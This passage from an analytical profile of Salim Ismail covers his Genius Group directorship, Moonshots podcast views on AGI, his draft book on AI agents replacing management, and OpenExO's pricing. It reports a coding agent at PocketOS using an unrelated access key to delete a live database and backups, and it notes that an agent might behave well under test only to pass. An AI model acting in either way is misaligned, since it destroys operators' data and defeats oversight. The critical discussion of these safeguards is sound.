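In September 2017, Bloomberg reported that Ismail was joining Rokk3r Fuel, a Miami venture-capital firm launched that March, as a general partner, one of the people who run a fund and choose its investments. By May 2018 the fund had added his ExO brand to its name, and a press release described "Rokk3r Fuel ExO" as a $150 million global fund. New funds often advertise the amount they hope to raise, so investors may not have put in the full $150 million. It is unclear what became of the fund, or when Ismail left it. His biography in the 2024 merger announcement mentions XPRIZE and Singularity University but not Rokk3r.

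### Genius Group

Genius Group, which sells mostly online courses for entrepreneurs, has been listed on NYSE American since April 2022. It appointed Ismail to its board in October 2023 and signed an agreement to merge with OpenExO in an all-share deal on 18 March 2024.

Ismail was therefore on both sides of the deal, as a director of one company and chief executive of the other. This is legal if a director declares his interest and the other directors approve the terms, and it isn't unusual among small companies. But the press release described him as OpenExO's founder without mentioning that he was already a Genius Group director, which an investor would have wanted to know.

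Hamilton wanted the combined company to reach $1 billion in annual revenue, 100 million students and 100 "Genius Cities", all within ten years. In these cities, the company would train students, businesses and officials to use AI. He said a city could be running in 12 months.

Ismail's own statement was about AI. He recalled that when he joined Singularity University in 2008, Ray Kurzweil was predicting AGI by 2029 and few people believed him, because "most humans think linearly while exponential technologies like AI progress exponentially". He said that many people now expected AGI even sooner, and that the merger came at "a critical time for humanity". In 2010 he had used the same contrast between linear and exponential thinking to explain financial crises and pandemics. It fits AGI better, since expectations about AGI had moved towards Kurzweil's date.

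The plan also depended on a third company, FatBrain AI. According to an announcement on PR Newswire, FatBrain's chief executive, Peter Ritz, and its executive chair, Michael Moe, would join Genius Group's board once that deal closed. Genius Group wrote in its annual report that the purchase "ultimately failed to complete" and had led to several legal actions. It listed the dispute as in arbitration, with a claim filed under US racketeering law. The company's list of cases does not name Ismail as a party.

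Genius Group blamed much of its bad year on the episode, saying it had shifted its attention to AI education because it expected the deal. Its education revenue fell from $18.6 million in 2023 to $7.9 million in 2024.

Ismail and three other directors resigned in October 2024. All four independent directors listed in the company's next annual report had joined that month. The report's account of the board introduces the new directors but gives no reason for the departures, and there is no clear public explanation from Ismail. The collapse of the FatBrain deal is an obvious possible reason, but this is not established, and directors also leave over strategy, money or personal disagreements.

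Ismail left the board of Genius Group in 2024 after about a year, though some online biographies still call him its chairman. It is unclear whether he ever held that post. The annual report describes Hamilton as chief executive and chairman since 2015, with no interruption, but a short biography could easily omit a few months when someone else was chairman, so Ismail may have held the post briefly.

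The same biographies state that OpenExO merged with Genius Group in 2024. It almost certainly didn't. The March agreement was conditional on approval from the exchange, among other things, and OpenExO is missing from the list of principal subsidiaries at the end of that year. The staff figures point the same way. Genius Group had 133 employees and contractors, and the numbers it gives for its individual companies add up to exactly 133 without OpenExO. (OpenExO is also absent from the list of material contracts, but so is FatBrain, so that omission means little.)

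Most likely, the agreement lapsed or the two sides dropped it, though it isn't clear when. Genius Group's history of the year explains why the FatBrain purchase failed but does not mention an OpenExO merger. It would probably have mentioned one that closed and was undone within nine months. The glossary in the company's *Form 20-F* for 2025 does not list OpenExO among that year's acquisitions either, though it includes two South African safari lodges, a café and a majority stake in an Indonesian school.

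Hamilton said in the merger announcement that Genius Group had launched its learning platform, GeniusU, on the ExO model's principles, and the 2024 annual report supports this. The platform had staff on demand, with more than 13,000 teachers and partners, many of them working for commission. It also had a community of millions, an AI assistant that recommended courses, and digital credits to keep students engaged. These four attributes are enough to qualify as an ExO by the model's rule of thumb. In 2024 the group earned about $59,000 in revenue per member of staff and made an operating loss of $30.1 million. One bad year that included a failed acquisition doesn't refute the model, but a study that looks only at fast-growing companies would have left Genius Group out.

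## Podcast, keynotes and views on AI, 2024 to 2026

Ismail became a regular on Moonshots, Peter Diamandis's technology podcast, while he sat on Genius Group's board. He has reached a large audience with his views on AI through the show, and since 2026 he has also used it to promote his next book.

### Moonshots

Ismail had already been a guest on the show when he became a regular in February 2024 with episode 84. Ray Data Co's *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech* describes it as the first of the "WTF" episodes, in which he and Diamandis discussed the week's technology news. Entrepreneur Dave Blundin and physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross joined later. Blundin was probably a regular by April 2025, since Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 166* (2025) notes his absence. A slide in Ismail's May 2026 keynote, *The Organizational Singularity*, shows all four as the hosts.

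Diamandis introduces a topic, often with a clip of someone from an AI company, and the others argue about it. Ismail supplies many of the analogies, and in the early episodes he often expected change to take longer than the others did. When OpenAI released examples from its video generator Sora in 2024, Diamandis declared "Hollywood RIP", while Ismail thought full disruption would take ten years, according to Ray Data Co's *Bitcoin Surge, AI Job Loss, & 2024 AGI Predictions w/ Salim Ismail* (2024).

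In *The 2026 Timeline* (2026), an episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, Ismail asked to do "a little rant" and compared technological change to heating ice. He said money began as goats and seashells, which moved slowly (ice), then became letters of credit (water) and finally Bitcoin (steam). He worried that "stable structures don't form in a vapor state", and gave the example of the Arab Spring, which spread quickly online but left no lasting institutions.

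Wissner-Gross took the opposite view, arguing that societies hide new technology behind familiar forms, so that a passenger uses a driverless car much like any other car. Ismail replied that cars are as wide as they are because roads were built for horse-drawn buggies, and that people still type on QWERTY keyboards. Both are examples of old forms surviving, so they support Wissner-Gross's argument better than Ismail's.

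Ray Data Co's summaries are machine-generated and not always reliable about who said what. Ray Data Co reports that Blundin preferred benchmarks to definitions of AGI in the January 2026 episode, but the transcript attributes a very similar remark to Wissner-Gross. The summaries are the main written record of Ismail's remarks on the show in 2024 and 2025, so his exact words from those years are uncertain.

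### His objection to AGI

Ismail thinks people talk about AGI too loosely. In February 2024 he argued that nobody has defined intelligence, so it is unclear what it would mean for AI to "overtake" people. He said IQ tests measure only two of about twelve facets of intelligence. In October 2025, according to Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 202* (2025), he counted 14 definitions of AGI and no agreed test, and complained that people confuse computing speed with emotional, spatial, musical and spiritual intelligence. By January 2026 he was calling AGI a "completely complementary form of intelligence" that adds to human intelligence instead of copying it.

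He has a point. Overtaking is easy to define in chess, where one player wins, but much harder for a system that writes better code than most programmers yet can't fold a shirt.

He doesn't apply the objection consistently, though. In the same February 2024 episode, he said that we had already "hit the singularity in AI" because change was outrunning our ability to process it. There is no agreed test for that either. A month later, in announcing the Genius Group merger, he cited people's shortening timelines for AGI. In April 2025, discussing a chart of AI models' IQ scores, he said that AI's IQ has no ceiling, while people cluster around 100.

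In the February 2025 episode, Ismail debated Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's research lab for ambitious projects. According to Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 153* (2025), Gawdat argued that AGI had in effect arrived and that quibbling over definitions missed the point. He cited the high scores of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Ismail expected mainstream change to take about ten years, and gave self-driving cars as an example of a technology that worked long before most people could use it. These positions are compatible, since Ismail was describing how soon people will adopt the capabilities that Gawdat said AI already has.

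They differ more deeply over who should be in charge. Gawdat predicted five to seven bad years, ending when people give AI real authority to make decisions and its logic overrides their competitive instincts. That August, Fortune (2025) quoted him saying AGI would be "better at everything than humans, including being a CEO". Ismail's book draft keeps a named person responsible for every consequential decision and describes a company's purpose as "the one thing AI cannot generate". He offers little argument for this claim, and AI can already write passable mission statements.

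In January 2026 Wissner-Gross said that general intelligence had arrived long ago and called the AGI debate a Rorschach test. Blundin thought the debate was already irrelevant to anyone who, like him, worked with AI seven or eight hours a day.

The best reply to Ismail is that people can measure what matters about AI without defining intelligence. A company that wants to automate its accounts department needs to know the AI's cost and error rate. A government worried about engineered viruses needs to know whether a model can help someone make one. Ismail reasons the same way in his draft when he estimates that AI agents can do 80–90% of middle managers' coordination work. His objection is a good reason to distrust any single date for AGI, but not to expect less disruption or danger.

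### *The Organizational Singularity*

OpenExO's *Organizational Singularity Markdown File (v24)* describes itself as the draft of an upcoming book. Ismail wrote it with contributors and released this version in June 2026. The "organizational singularity" is his name for the point at which AI makes management by human hierarchy obsolete.

The argument starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist. A furniture maker who hired a different bookkeeper every morning would have to find one, agree a price and check the work each day, so it is cheaper to employ someone and tell them what to do. Coase answered that firms exist where organising work internally costs less than buying it on the market.

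Hierarchies add work of their own, such as approvals, status meetings and reports. Ismail argues in *The Organizational Singularity* that AI agents can search, negotiate, monitor and pass on information so cheaply that the case for the traditional firm "collapses". The company survives as an "accountability shell" that holds legal responsibility and sets the purpose while agents do most of the work.

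His most interesting evidence is a 2026 preprint by Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins University. Ju found that 74% of 65 common business processes need no coordination to reach a correct result, because new information never overturns an earlier conclusion. For instance, staff can collect receipts in any order, but two teams can't both spend the last $10,000 in a budget. Ismail adds in a footnote that the share was 42% in a much larger set of tasks, and that a correct result is not necessarily a good one.

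Ismail's argument from Coase for the end of the traditional firm is weak, though he makes a better case for fewer middle managers. Coase compared the cost of hiring outsiders with the cost of running a company, and AI agents should lower both. If both fell by 90%, firms might stay the same size or even grow. Ismail also concedes that some costs "migrate" into checking the agents' output and deciding how far to trust it.

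Ismail believes companies have an "immune system" that attacks new ideas, so he advises chief executives of companies with more than 50 employees to set up an "Edge Twin", a separate unit of three to five people and a group of AI agents. The unit rebuilds one process, runs the new version alongside the old one, and takes over the process once the new version does better. Then it starts on the next process. This partly answers critics of separate innovation units like Brickhouse, because the Edge Twin keeps the work instead of handing it back.

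### How the AI unit would process an invoice

Ismail's main example is paying invoices. Suppose a known supplier emails a bill for $4,200. One agent extracts the details from the PDF. A second compares them with the purchase order and delivery record, and checks whether the supplier's bank details have changed recently. A third applies the company's rules, which allow automatic approval up to $10,000 if everything matches. It can approve the bill but can't pay it, so a fourth agent enters it in the accounts and schedules the payment. All this takes eight seconds without any human involvement.

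An analyst reviews larger bills up to $50,000, the controller those up to $250,000, and the chief financial officer anything above that. The system also holds suspicious bills of any size. In one scenario, a $7,500 invoice matches one the company paid 67 days earlier, except for the invoice number. The system stops the payment and contacts the supplier, who confirms that the invoice is a duplicate.

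Before any of this replaces the old process, the company runs both on the same invoices for at least 30 days, or 60 to 90 days for riskier work. During that time, the agents propose decisions, staff make them, and the company records every disagreement. It sets the standard for success in advance and shuts down the old process once the new one meets it.

Ismail reports that each employee goes from handling 1,200 invoices a month to 12,000, so a company with 30,000 invoices a month would need 2.5 people instead of 25. The example explains the design clearly, but it isn't evidence that the design works, because he names no company that achieved this and his starting figures are inconsistent. At the 11 minutes he allows per invoice, 1,200 invoices would take 220 hours a month, well over a full-time job.

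His main measure of success is also risky. He wants the rate at which people overrule the agents to fall. It will fall if the agents improve or if bored reviewers start approving everything. The company would have to slip known errors into the reviewers' queue to tell which had happened.

### What the safeguards cover

The agents are also supposed to improve the process as they run it. An agent might detect that the controller always approves one supplier's bills and propose raising that supplier's limit, or it might rewrite its own instructions to read blurry scans better. Ismail calls this "workflow-level recursive improvement, not AGI-style architectural self-modification". The second phrase refers to AI that redesigns itself, which he thinks his business case doesn't need.

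The distinction is useful, but he blurs it in the invoice example, where the system "automatically tunes model weights", the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. That goes further than editing instructions, though it is still far from AI designing its successor.

He proposes four main checks on these improvements:

- The company keeps a numbered version of every change.
- It tests each change before putting it to use. The agent that reads invoices, for example, must also extract at least 97% of the details correctly from a set of 200 every day.
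- If performance drops, the system automatically goes back to an earlier version.
- A named person answers for each agent.

There are also searchable logs, limits on what each agent can access, and kill switches that the company tries out every quarter.

These measures deal with mistakes, fraud, slow declines in quality and agents that exceed their authority. As an example of an agent exceeding its authority, Ismail cites PocketOS, a start-up whose coding agent deleted its live database and three months of backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent had been fixing a login problem when it found an unrelated access key and used it. Routine accuracy tests would probably have missed this. Either narrower permissions on the key or a rule that a person must approve deletions would have prevented it, and Ismail recommends both. He also wants companies to enforce such limits outside the model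 instead of relying only on instructions to the model. The advice is sound, and most of it is ordinary good practice in software and accounting.

The draft also covers risks to workers and the danger of the world splitting into incompatible AI blocs, but it does not discuss losing control of advanced AI. Its tests work only if an agent behaves the same way under test as it does on the job, and a capable system with aims of its own might behave well just to pass them. The omission is reasonable for an invoice agent, but it is a serious gap at the scale Ismail describes, with AI mostly running banks, factories and government agencies by 2036.

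### Keynotes, regulation and catastrophic risk

Ismail turned the draft's argument into his standard keynote. In April 2026, before speaking at the supply-chain trade show Modex in Atlanta, he wrote to OpenExO subscribers that every organisation would become "AI-native". According to publicity for an interview that month, Digital Disruption's *The AI Comet Has Struck* (2026), he explains that AI is "doubling every 8–10 weeks". The publicity doesn't specify what is doubling, but at that rate it would grow about 37 to 90 times in a year.

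In May he told KPMG's AI Made Real summit in Toronto that most organisations wouldn't survive the next decade in their current form. According to Digital Journal, he said that Marriott had thought of the ideas behind Airbnb, Booking.com and TripAdvisor, and would be worth three times as much if it had spun them out as companies. This seems to understate the difficulty of building those companies, since many people had similar ideas and very few built an Airbnb.

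When an audience member asked whether government policy could control AI, Ismail replied, "How freaked out do you want to be?" The reporter concluded that he wasn't optimistic, which seems right. But the reply was a joke, and the reporter didn't mention any policy that Ismail supported or opposed.

He has made few other public statements on the subject. In February 2024 he and Diamandis discussed the combination of AI and biotechnology as the most dangerous one, and the Asilomar conferences as a model for self-regulation. Biologists met at Asilomar, in California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. Asilomar is an awkward model because the scientists had already paused some of their experiments, and the US government then wrote rules for the laboratories it funded. Ray Data Co, in its summary of the episode, found no serious engagement with AI safety beyond the idea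 that the "good guys will catch up".

In the draft, Ismail recommends audits and kill switches for the AI that governments use, and urges company boards to set rules for agents before regulators do. These proposals cover organisations that use AI, not the companies that develop the most powerful models. He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on pausing AI development. In 2009 he said that people needed to be "a step ahead" of such technology, and he has since explained what that means for a company but not for a government.

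### The forecasts

The draft ends with three imagined organisations in 2036.

| Organisation | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2036 | Reduction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 28,000 | 3,200 | 89% | Four times as much |
| Retail bank | 92,000 | 11,000 | 88% | No figure |
| Licensing agency | 14,000 | 3,800 | 73% | Same licences, much faster |

The slides for Ismail's August 2026 presentation of *The Organizational Singularity* go further, describing a 2036 firm that has cut its staff from 500 to 50 and is "100x more Performant". The hundredfold figure seems to mean output per employee, since a tenth of the staff would do ten times the work. His own examples show much smaller gains in output per employee, about 35-fold at the manufacturer and less than fourfold at the agency. The agency's budget falls by only a third, from $2.1 billion to $1.4 billion.

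These numbers are not based on any study or model. The jc-aiwiki notes on his May 2026 Moonshots episode describe them as "assertions, not benchmarks". Ismail expects his forecasts to be wrong in the details but right in direction, which makes them very hard to refute. He does offer one testable prediction, that by 2028 companies with Edge Twins will have outperformed those that simply bought AI assistants for their existing departments.

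The job losses that Ismail cites in the draft are so far much smaller than those in his three imagined organisations. The number of managers at public companies fell by 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025, and employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 13% since 2022. His most extreme example, the payments company Block, cut about 40% of its staff in early 2026, still far less than the imagined cuts. He also cites a Gartner finding that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, so larger cuts could still come.

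Ismail presents call centres as an industry that has already completed the change, so they should provide stronger evidence. His main example is the payments company Klarna, where he writes that an AI agent "replaced 700 full-time support workers". When he and Diamandis discussed Klarna in 2024, however, the claim was that its chatbot did the equivalent of 700 agents' work, which does not mean that 700 people lost their jobs.

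The forecasts also reverse his earlier view. In May 2023 he and Diamandis argued that AI wouldn't eliminate jobs, giving as one example that cash machines hadn't eliminated bank tellers, according to Ray Data Co's *How AI Will Change Business Forever With Salim Ismail* (2023). Three years later, he imagined a bank cutting 88% of its staff. AI had improved enormously by then, so he had good reason to change his mind, but he doesn't explain in the draft why he did.

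### What OpenExO sells

Ismail has a financial interest in executives believing these claims. OpenExO's *ExO Leap* advertises a coaching programme based on the draft for $7,500 a month, with the first three months ($22,500) due upfront. A more intensive programme, in which OpenExO's staff help build the new unit, costs $120,000 for 90 days. OpenExO reports that more than 400 companies applied for the intensive programme's ten places, which would bring in $1.2 million if filled.

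In the August presentation, Ismail showed how 136 founders and executives had scored their own companies on his questionnaire, which rated 78% of the companies as not yet ready for the change. The next slides explained how to join the cheaper programme. The seller may believe in the programme, but it also profits from it and designed the test used to show customers that they need help.

OpenExO's guarantee refunds only the first month, and only if a client attends four calls, completes the preparatory work and still hasn't selected, mapped and scored a process. It doesn't cover a new process that fails to save money. Ismail warns in the draft that most Edge Twins will fail to become the new centre of their company, but the sales page doesn't include this warning.

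OpenExO promises clients a first process running on agents within 60 days. Under its schedule, clients finish the agents' specifications on day 40, so the new process can have run for at most 20 days by day 60, which is less than the 30-day minimum Ismail himself sets for a trial.
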